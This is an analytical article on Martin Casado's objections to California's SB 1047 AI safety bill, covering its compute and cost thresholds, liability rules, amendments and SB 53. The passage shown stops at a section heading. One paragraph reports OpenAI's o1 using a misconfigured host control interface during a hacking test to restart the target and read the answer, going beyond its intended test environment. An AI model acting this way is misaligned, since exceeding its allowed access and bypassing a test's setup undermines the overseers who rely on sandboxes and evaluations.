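# Martin Casado's objections to SB 1047: compute thresholds, developer liability and the shutdown requirement

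## The bill, its amendments and Casado's part in the opposition

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill. Trade associations, the AI company OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

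Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), became one of the bill's most prominent opponents. He and his colleagues objected to the size thresholds that determined which models the bill covered, the liability it placed on developers, and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

### What a developer would have had to do

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer first had to determine whether a planned model was a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total and required computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to change what it does, produced a new covered model only if it started from a covered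 model, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, misuse and tampering, including by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded and patient intruders). By then, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and operation. Versions of the bill differed on which copies of the model the shutdown had to cover.

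The bill also required developers to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol and review it every year.

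Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
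- other harms of comparable severity.

The developer had to keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and to take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer made that judgement without needing an official's approval before release, though the state could contest it afterwards.

The bill required an outside auditor to examine the developer's compliance each year from January 2026. A senior officer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement every year, and the company had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue over violations. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

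### Ten rounds of amendment

The legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August, so an objection that was accurate in April could be out of date by the final vote. For example, the amendments changed how sure a developer had to be of a model's safety. The text of 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and escaped most of the other duties. The legislature kept this "positive safety determination" in its text of 8 April. By mid-May it had become an optional "limited duty exemption", and on 5 June the legislature changed its standard to "reasonable assurance".

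The Assembly committee then removed the exemption entirely, so every covered model was subject to all the bill's duties. Wiener accepted the committee's changes at the hearing, as the CalMatters transcript shows. The last big revision came in August, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, summarized it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The revision dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office to supervise developers, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.

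Even people who followed the bill closely could lose track of its amendments. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, a commentary hostile to the bill, attributed a $100 million threshold to the July revision, although the threshold had been in the text since 5 June.

| Text of (2024) | Main change |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Bill introduced; covers models above 10^26 operations or of similar performance, with no cost test |
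| 20 March | Ties the similar-performance test to computing power |
| 8 April | Drops the words "in 2024" from the 10^26 test |
| 16 April, 30 April, 16 May | Over these three texts, the mandatory safety determination becomes an optional exemption |
| 5 June | Adds the $100 million cost test, drops the similar-performance test, narrows the shutdown duty |
| 20 June | Ends the exemption; adds a Board of Frontier Models, adjustable compute thresholds from 2027 and outside audits from 2028 |
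| 3 July | Limited revision; perjury clause and Frontier Model Division stay |
| 19 August | Removes both; adopts "reasonable care"; adds the $10 million floor for fine-tuning; narrows civil penalties |
| 22 August | Last amendments; audits now due from 2026 |
| 3 September | Final text enrolled after votes of 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate |

### Casado's background and interests

Casado's background is in computer systems rather than machine-learning research. According to his firm's profile, a16z's *Martin Casado*, he began his career at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working on large-scale simulations for the Department of Defense, and then worked on networking and cybersecurity for the intelligence agencies. At Stanford he helped pioneer software-defined networking, in which central software controls how traffic is routed, a job previously done by individual switches.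 He co-founded the networking company Nicira, which VMware bought in 2012 for $1.26 billion. He joined a16z in 2016 and leads its infrastructure practice, which includes much of the firm's AI investing.

He also helped create and teach a Stanford course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, a defense secretary under President Clinton. Most of his comparisons come from this background. He compares SB 1047 to the arguments over cryptography, digital rights and the early internet, in which he was active as a student, and to the limits on computing power in the 1990s.

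Casado's firm had a stake in the outcome. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast interview with Sriram Krishnan and Aarthi Ramamurthy, he said he worked with a number of private companies that would be doing $100 million training runs, and he called his view of the threshold "fairly biased" for that reason. He didn't name the companies, so it is unclear how many would also have crossed the 10^26 compute threshold. His current board seats include the AI companies World Labs, Cursor and Ideogram. In the interview, he cited the founder of World Labs, the prominent AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, as one of the credible Californian voices against the bill.

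Casado insisted that nobody at a16z had told him to campaign and that the matter was personal. By December 2024 he was less comfortable with his role. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said at a conference, as reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024). He thought that someone in his position should be one voice among others, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation". His ally Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, celebrated the veto in a letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024), which thanked Casado first and credited him with having "organized significant community efforts".

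### Where his views are on record

The earliest source is a set of posts on X from April 2024, when the bill had no cost test and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations as well as models of similar performance. The posts are evidence of Casado's initial objections, but not of his view of the wording that passed.

The Krishnan and Ramamurthy interview is the fullest statement of Casado's case. The hosts published it on 28 August, minutes after the Assembly vote, but had recorded it the week before. Krishnan mentions that OpenAI's letter against the bill had come out the previous day, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) dates that letter to 21 August. That would put the recording on 22 August, the day of the last amendments. Casado chose to describe the "spirit rather than the letter" of the bill because its wording was "really in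 flux".

This makes the interview good evidence of Casado's reasons but less reliable on what the bill's clauses said. For instance, he said a state entity would audit large models, but the final text required developers to hire independent auditors. The hosts were not neutral either. Krishnan was Casado's partner at a16z and declared his opposition to the bill at the outset, though he put the supporters' arguments to Casado at some length.

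*Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (16 December 2024), an essay Casado wrote after the fight over the bill, contains his most careful definition of the risk that would justify new law. It does not go through the bill's provisions. A later a16z podcast on AI policy records how he saw the fight in hindsight.

Other people at a16z, including the partner Anjney Midha, also spoke against the bill, and their arguments are easily misattributed to Casado. The firm's formal position came out of an exchange of letters with Wiener. On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused the two investment firms of misleading startup founders. He said it was false that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee harm, that the bill would in effect ban open-source releases, and that companies would leave California to escape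 it. He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, and noted that a16z had engaged late.

Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, signed the firm's reply, dated 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He defended the firm's statements under seven headings, from the burden on startups to the treatment of open-source models, and added that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce. He was responding to the text before the August amendments. Those came seventeen days later and removed two of the provisions he had criticised, the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. The letter is evidence of the firm's position more than of Casado's.

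### The premise: marginal risk

Casado's particular objections rest on a general one. He argues that AI systems are software, which decades of law already govern, so anyone who proposes new rules must first show a "marginal risk". In the December essay he defines this as a new class of risk that a new technology brings and that existing policy cannot handle without a fundamental shift. His main example is the internet. He said in the Krishnan and Ramamurthy interview that policymakers could point to a new kind of attack, the Morris worm, which spread from machine to machine and disabled them, and to a new strategic problem, since the countries that relied most on networks were the most exposed. In his view, no one had shown that AI could do harm beyond what "software connected to a network" could already do. He wanted public money for research into the question. If the research came too slowly,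 he would regulate particular uses, such as deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, but not the development of models.

Wiener's bill also included a comparison of this kind. The February text counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, and the final text excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But Wiener left the comparison to each developer, one model at a time, after the law took effect, while Casado wanted researchers to settle it for AI in general before legislators wrote the law. SB 1047 also measured harm in casualties and dollars, so a much larger attack of a familiar type could qualify as a critical harm, whereas Casado's definition depends on whether the type of risk is new.

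Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, complaining, much as Casado had, that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group on frontier models, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

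## Do compute and cost thresholds track risk?

Casado mainly objected that the thresholds measured the wrong thing. In the Krishnan and Ramamurthy interview he said there was not "a shred of evidence" linking safety to the number of operations in a training run. He called size and danger "orthogonal axes". He said he could spend a million dollars training a model on classified information to do something very dangerous, or a hundred million on one that was "totally benign".

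Casado also argued that large models might be safer than small ones. Krishnan had suggested that a model might create a new neurotoxin. Casado answered that large general models can't do novel things like that, because they average over their training data. He said his a16z colleague Vijay Pande had looked at one supposedly novel neurotoxin from an AI system and found that all its components were already highly toxic, so combining them took no insight. But he said a small, single-purpose model like AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures), built with sensitive data, could create novel weapons "for sure". On this view, a size threshold burdens the safer models instead of the more dangerous ones.

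Casado also argued that industry soon passes any fixed figure, and that limits on computing power had already failed in the late 1990s. He said that a startup could afford a $100 million training run, and that it was "very hard" to know how to account for the $100 million.

### How the test changed

SB 1047's early similar-performance test would have covered smaller models each year. Under the text of 16 April, a model qualified if its training compute was large enough to suggest performance on standard benchmarks similar to that of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, models would need less compute to reach that performance.

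That partly answered Casado's objection, because the standard was performance and the operation count only set the reference point. It did not address his weapons example, since the benchmarks measured general ability and a specialized toxin model might score badly on all of them.

The April text also covered the case of a harmless $100 million model. A developer could claim the limited duty exemption if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and would have no greater general capability than that model.

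Both provisions disappeared in June, and a model now had to pass both the compute and cost tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected to the pairing in his blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." The change helped startups, one of Casado's concerns, but it made coverage depend more on size, which concerned him more.

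The state's power to reset the operation thresholds from 2027 replaced the lost provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had required any new threshold to reflect the scientific literature and apply to the models posing the greatest risk, so Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to complain in the August letter that there were "no requirements or guardrails" on this power. In the final text, the California Legislature also told the agency to consider how much compute had been used for models already identified as reasonably likely to cause a critical harm. This would have given the compute threshold the empirical basis that Casado said it lacked, though not before 2027.

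### The startup with $130 million

To show how low the cost threshold was, Casado imagined a startup that had worked on one model for five years and raised $130 million, 80% of it for GPUs, the chips used for training. The GPU share would be $104 million, apparently just over the threshold.

But the final text valued a model's training compute at average cloud prices, so what the company had paid for its chips was irrelevant. A startup that owns $104 million of GPUs also uses them for experiments, other models and serving customers, while the definition counted only the cost of training the model in question. The a16z letter has the same problem, because it cites startups that had raised well over $100 million as evidence that they would cross the threshold.

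If the startup did spend $104 million on cloud computing for one model, it would pass the cost test, and coverage would then depend on how many operations the money bought. Estimates of the price of 10^26 operations varied considerably in 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, put it at about $100 million. Mowshowitz cited rough arithmetic by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that gave $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The think tank CNAS, in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), started from about $155 million.

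| Price of 10^26 operations | Operations for $104 million | Covered model? |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million (Clark) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| $100 million (Foley & Lardner) | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes, barely |
| $110 million (Clark, A100s) | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| $155 million (CNAS) | 6.7 × 10^25 | No |

So Casado's startup could have been a covered developer, but only if it spent nearly all its money on one model and bought its computing cheaply. In March, Clark (2024) wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run.

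Casado had a stronger objection when he asked what counts as a run. Training runs fail and restart, and developers build new versions on old ones. The definition did not settle whether an abandoned run belonged in the total, which it left to the developer's reasonable assessment. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for this kind of counting, which lawmakers in several jurisdictions now rely on. The ambiguity would have mattered to a company close to the threshold, but a company spending a billion dollars would have been a covered developer under any counting method.

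### Which test would have decided coverage

The bill covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute limit and the cost limit. At $155 million for 10^26 operations, any model over the compute limit was also over the cost limit, so the operation count decided whether a model was covered. CNAS projected that the price would fall to about $31 million by 2029, at which point the cost limit would decide instead. Hardware improvements alone would roughly account for that drop. CNAS's figures have performance per dollar doubling every 2.1 years, or increasing by a factor of about 5.2 over five years, which would reduce $155 million to $30 million.

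If 10^26 operations cost $31 million, a developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $93 million and have no obligations under the bill. The cost test would then determine which models were covered, and the effective compute threshold would be about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. On the CNAS trend, this happens once the price of 10^26 operations falls below $100 million, about sixteen months after the starting point. If Clark's $70 million figure was right, it had already happened when the legislature voted.

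The agency could not have corrected this. It could have raised the compute threshold, but lowering it would have had no effect on models that cost less than $100 million, and the agency had no power to change the dollar figure. The Assembly committee recognized the problem in June and said the legislature might have to change that figure.

Better algorithms widen the gap further by reducing the number of operations a given capability requires. CNAS estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight to nine months. Combined with cheaper hardware, that cuts the cost of any given level of capability by a factor of roughly 1,000 in five years. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, similarly projects that capability that cost over $150 million in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028. A model that cheap could still have qualified under the April text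 through the similar-performance test, but the final text would not have covered it.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that developers have increased their use of compute faster than its price has fallen, so the cost of training notable models has risen. The bill's final wording would therefore have continued to cover frontier models, while no longer covering new models trained with only as much compute as earlier frontier models.

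### Did industry outrun the number?

Casado said that industry had caught up with the threshold of 10^26 operations "within a year and a half", and that even small companies had done so quickly. The threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, less than ten months before the interview, and no known model had reached it. In June the Assembly committee had said that the most advanced models used about a tenth of that compute. Casado also said that the bill, if enacted that day, would have applied to Meta's open models because they cost over $100 million to train. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well short of the compute threshold.

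His remark did much better as a forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its dataset above 10^26. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, less than sixteen months after the executive order. xAI was a private company under two years old, but it had raised billions of dollars and was not the kind of small firm Casado had in mind.

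Epoch AI, a research group, projected in May 2025 that there would be about 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios). Its median projection for 2030 is over 200. These figures include only notable, publicly known models and don't separately count later versions built on the same training run. The researchers concluded that a regulator would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold, which is close to what Casado had said. SB 1047's agency could have raised the threshold, and the cost test would have excluded some of the cheaper models even if it hadn't.

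In its letter, a16z argued that models were already exceeding the bill's compute threshold. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and expected that number to triple within a year. But that limit applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already a covered model. The three models were trained from scratch, for which the limit was 10^26 operations, and in August 2024 there was no known covered model for anyone to fine-tune.

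Casado's comparison with the 1990s needs a similar correction. The American export controls of that decade restricted sales of fast computers to certain countries, and they measured speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. According to the letter, an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations per second and would have fallen under them. SB 1047 instead counted the total operations in a training run. An iPhone 14 running continuously would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26, so ordinary consumer devices were never going to cross it the way they crossed the old one. But both rules set a fixed number while the price of computing keeps falling, and in that respect the precedent is a fair warning.

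### Does size predict danger?

Casado's two examples show that a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A threshold can still be useful if large models are more likely than small ones to have dangerous capabilities. The evidence since 2024 supports him on specialized models but counts against him on general ones.

The best example supporting his view comes from biology. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The usual estimate of training compute (six times the parameters times the units of data) gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the threshold. In September 2025 researchers at Arc and Stanford used fine-tuned Evo models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly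 300 designs tested, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people, and Evo 2's developers had kept viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Still, small, specialised models had helped create something new and biological, much as Casado had described, and no version of SB 1047 would have covered them.

This success is awkward for him because his case rested on no one having shown a marginal risk from AI. If focused models can create novel weapons "for sure", then the marginal risk he wanted evidence of exists, and his complaint becomes that SB 1047 regulated the wrong models.

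Some general models below the threshold have also become very capable. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one. The same estimate puts R1's base model at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek put the rental cost of that model's final training run at under $6 million. Anthropic told One Useful Thing, a newsletter by the business professor Ethan Mollick, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It came out within days of Grok-3, and Mollick had grouped the two as the start of a new generation. SB 1047 would have covered Grok-3 if its training cost over $100 million, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and new model designs also raise capability.

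Yet larger general models do tend to be more capable. CNAS cites research finding that overall benchmark performance rises fairly smoothly with training compute. The relationship is loose, and the biggest model is not always the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls the disappointment with OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Still, if more capable models give more help to someone planning an attack, compute should also correlate with risk. Anthropic has measured how much help its models give.

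In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Before the release, it had asked groups of people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would give serious help to a novice, so it released that model under stricter safeguards and kept Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ones. The groups were small, and drafting a plan is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic also doesn't publish its training compute, so the result can't show that 10^26 was the right threshold. But the larger model gave more help, and because the control group had the internet, the trial measured something close to marginal risk. Casado could reply that bioweapons are an old class of risk, but the finding is still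 relevant because the test in SB 1047 was the scale of the harm.

Casado's explanation for why large models were safe, that they could only average their data, has held up less well. If it were right, they should not be able to discover anything. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses general Gemini models to propose programs and an automatic checker to test them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method, known since 1969, needed 49. This removes the general reason Casado gave for thinking that a model couldn't design a toxin, though a result in mathematics does not show that one can.

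Krishnan had also asked Casado about a model breaking out of its "sandbox", the closed environment in which developers test it, but Casado's reply dealt only with the neurotoxin. Three weeks later OpenAI reported an early and minor case. During a hacking exercise for its o1 model, the target machine failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the computer hosting the test, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer from there. It stayed on OpenAI's test equipment. But the Morris worm, Casado's example of a risk that did justify new policy, spread by methods its author had written into it, whereas o1 worked out its own route. This may be something "software connected to a network" could not do before.

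### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that they are crude. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend them because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it, and the rule exempts small developers. A capability test has none of these advantages, since it requires a finished model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute as an initial filter for choosing which models get closer scrutiny and some precautions, with other measures used to assess danger.

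SB 1047 largely followed this pattern, since crossing the threshold brought scrutiny, not a ban. Casado's benign $100 million model would have gone on sale after testing, paperwork and audits. Those would have cost money, but the company would already have spent $100 million on computing. His dangerous $1 million model is the more serious problem, because a model that the filter misses gets no further review. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this. It presumes that models above 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities, but developers can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate smaller models. By the time SB 1047 passed, it gave regulators no such power.

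Governor Newsom's veto centered on the small models that the bill left out. Newsom (2024) warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that a law confined to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, which resembles Casado's preference for regulating applications. But he disagreed with Casado about when to regulate. He wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". Taken alone, his point about small models is a reason to extend the bill to them.

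The law he signed a year later, SB 53, did not do so. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops the cost test. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles part of Casado's accounting question. Developers above the threshold must publish information about new models and report serious incidents. The heavier duties, including a published safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. According to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the revenue test was $100 million when it was added to the bill, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Casado's company with $130 million from investors and few sales would have only the lighter duties, however it counted its GPUs. Because SB 53 has no cost test, falling prices will bring more developers under the law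 each year, whereas under SB 1047 they would have exempted some. Evo 2 is still outside the law because it used only 2% of the threshold.

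## Who would have been liable, and for what?

The thresholds only determined which developers had duties under SB 1047. Casado's harshest criticism was of the liability developers could face for failing in those duties. At the December 2024 conference, Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who shared the stage with him, counted 120 federal AI proposals in the previous year and 600 more in the states. Brice reported that Casado called SB 1047 the worst of them because it made developers liable. Casado conceded that this was "maybe" worth doing for AI, but said it broke with "30 to 40 years of policy".

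Casado had said in the Krishnan and Ramamurthy interview that nobody knew what the bill meant, and that this ambiguity alone changed the risk a large company took when it released a model. Anthropic had proposed many of the August amendments and was known for investing heavily in safety. As he understood the proposals, developers would have to make their best effort at safety, and courts would decide what that meant. He worried that courts would look to the company that invested most, and that firms without Anthropic's money or expertise would be liable for falling short of it.

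Earlier in the same interview, Casado gave a milder summary of the bill, saying a developer would face some liability if it had not followed "best practices" and its model led to catastrophic harm. The final text instead required reasonable care, and a developer could sometimes be liable without a catastrophe.

### From violation to penalty

Under the California Legislature's final text, the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules. Injured people got no new right to sue, but they kept whatever claims they had under other laws.

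A developer would have violated the bill by failing in any of its duties under it, even if nobody was hurt. Violations included never writing a safety protocol, ignoring the one it had, missing the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, and releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For any of these violations, a court could have issued an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

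For a civil penalty, the violation also had to occur in 2026 or later and either cause death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amount to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.

The court could also have awarded damages, which the bill did not cap, and the state's legal costs. Punitive damages would have been possible too, but California law reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness would not have been enough. Developers could not have used their terms of service to pass this liability on to customers. If a group of companies had unreasonably arranged its structure to escape liability, the court could have held all of them responsible.

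### What "materially enable" required

The bill's duty of care covered critical harms that a model might "cause or materially enable", a phrase the legislature did not define. Dean Ball, a policy researcher and critic of the bill, complained that "we don't know what materially enabled means" in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a podcast by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues for the legal publication Lawfare. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, replied that Wiener had insisted to him that the language was clear.

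Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, took the phrase to mean a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome. The bill's exclusions support this reading. Besides harm from information available elsewhere, they ruled out cases where a model was part of a larger system but did not materially add to that system's ability to do harm.

Some cases would still have been hard, such as when a model saves a skilled attacker six months of work on a weapon he would have finished anyway. A court would have had to decide whether speeding him up counted, so Casado had a point about ambiguity.

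The penalty clause applied to a violation that "causes" harm and did not mention enabling it. If a user carried out a deadly attack, the Attorney General would also have had to show that the developer's violation caused the deaths, even though the user chose to kill. Courts sometimes hold a defendant responsible for another person's foreseeable crime, but not automatically.

### Who answered for a modified model

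The final text's two limits for fine-tuning, one on operations and one on cost, also determined who was responsible for the resulting model. A company that exceeded both became the model's developer, with all of a developer's duties.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | The company that modified it |
| Fewer operations, but over $10 million | The original developer |
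| $10 million or less | Probably the original developer, though the definition left these copies out |

Casado, like many others, mentioned only the $10 million test, but in 2024 the operation count was harder to meet. At the prices in the previous section, $70 million to $155 million for 10^26 operations, reaching 3 × 10^25 would have cost between $21 million and $47 million. A company could therefore have spent $15 million on fine-tuning and left the original developer responsible for the result. The $10 million test would have become the harder one only when the price of 10^26 operations fell below about $33 million, which happens around 2029 on the CNAS projection.

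In the August letter for Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy read an earlier version of the rule very differently. He wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, including startups that build on open models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, traces this claim to a misreading of the word "developer". A startup that made small changes was not a developer, so it did not take on a developer's duties.

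The August amendments created a gap for cheap modifications. The final definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This gap matters because, according to Brookings, stripping the safeguards from the leading open models of the time took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50.

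The original developer would probably have been responsible anyway. Its tests had to address risks from later modification, including fine-tuning, and a court could find that the original model had materially enabled the harm without deciding how to classify the copy. Mowshowitz also assigned responsibility for cheap fine-tunes to the original developer.

### One death in a self-driving car

Casado used the example of a self-driving car to ask what the bill would mean for an ordinary accident. If a covered model were driving a car that killed one person, could the state penalize the developer, even though one death is far short of a critical harm?

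People who had read the bill closely disagreed about when a developer would be liable. On one reading, a developer would be liable only if it had been negligent about a catastrophe or had broken one of the bill's specific rules, because the law was about critical harm. On the other, the penalty clause required only a violation and a death, so a developer whose safety protocol was much worse than its competitors' might have to pay for a single accident.

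The text supports the second reading on how much harm was needed, because the clause lists "death or bodily harm to another human" and does not mention critical harm. Brookings was therefore wrong to write that the Attorney General could sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Mowshowitz's short summary contains a similar error.

But the first reading is right about what the developer must have done wrong. The duty of care concerned critical harm, so a developer whose model misjudged a wet road had not breached it, however careless its road testing. The violation also had to cause the death, and a poor plan for preventing bioweapons misuse would not cause a car crash. The developer would owe no penalty for an ordinary accident, though the victim's family could sue it under existing law.

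The developer could face a penalty, however, if it had neglected the cybersecurity that the bill required and an intruder tampered with the model, causing the car to kill someone. The missing protection would be a violation, and one death would be enough for a penalty. If the model had been trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million, or $30 million if the developer had already violated the law once, and damages would be added to that.

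### How courts would have judged a developer's care

Until August, the bill would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Ramaswamy complained that the bill's only guidance on this term was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The legislature then substituted "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. Brookings judged that the change probably made the safety standard less demanding and the law more predictable.

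The final text also required courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of "developers of comparably powerful models", and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive.

The comparison with other developers gives Casado's worry about Anthropic some basis. Few companies would have had covered models, so many of the comparisons would have included Anthropic's protocol. Anyone could have made these comparisons, because developers would have had to publish redacted protocols. Krishnan predicted in the interview that critics would use the published protocols to label open-source developers unsafe.

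Still, Casado overstated the danger. The list of factors for judging reasonable care did not include how much a developer spent on safety. Reasonable care means what a prudent developer would do, which can be well short of what the most careful developer does. A company whose safety protocol was comparable to other developers' protocols would have had evidence in its favour.

A harder problem was that nobody had settled what prudence requires for a frontier model. Frazier pointed out that researchers did not know which tests reveal whether a model could cause a critical harm. Ball made a similar complaint, but he thought publishing the safety plans was a good idea and would help clarify the standard. The August amendments thus reduced the vagueness Casado objected to without removing it.

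### Perjury, early penalties and the regulator

The perjury dispute was mostly between Wiener and Casado's colleagues. In its introduction to an interview with Anjney Midha, a16z warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the proposed regulator "could land a developer in jail for perjury". The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the stronger claim that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse.

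The stronger claim was false, because perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it to be false. An honest but mistaken forecast would not qualify. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring such charges because intent is hard to prove. Ramaswamy had a better argument. Because officers would have to swear to estimates of how large a harm might be and how likely their precautions were to fail, he expected their lawyers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative.

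The legislature removed the perjury clause in August, so a false statement carried only civil liability. A senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement with the same kinds of estimates, so Ramaswamy's point about defensive lawyering also applied to the amended bill.

The legislature narrowed, but did not abolish, penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. Ball recalled Anthropic's complaint that a company could face significant liability for a small procedural violation. After the amendments, such a violation could lead to a penalty only if it caused harm or created an imminent risk, although the Attorney General could still seek an injunction. Brookings thought the change greatly reduced the bill's protection, and Mowshowitz found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after a disaster.

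The legislature also dropped the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator. It kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve the state's rules on thresholds and audits and its guidance on preventing critical harm. Developers would have to consider that guidance but would not have to follow it. Ramaswamy had warned that courts often treat official guidelines, even nonbinding ones, as a sign of what is reasonable, and that concern still applied to the final text.

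None of these changes addressed Casado's main objection. The state could still sue a model's developer, and the penalty still grew with the cost of training the model.

### Was developer liability new?

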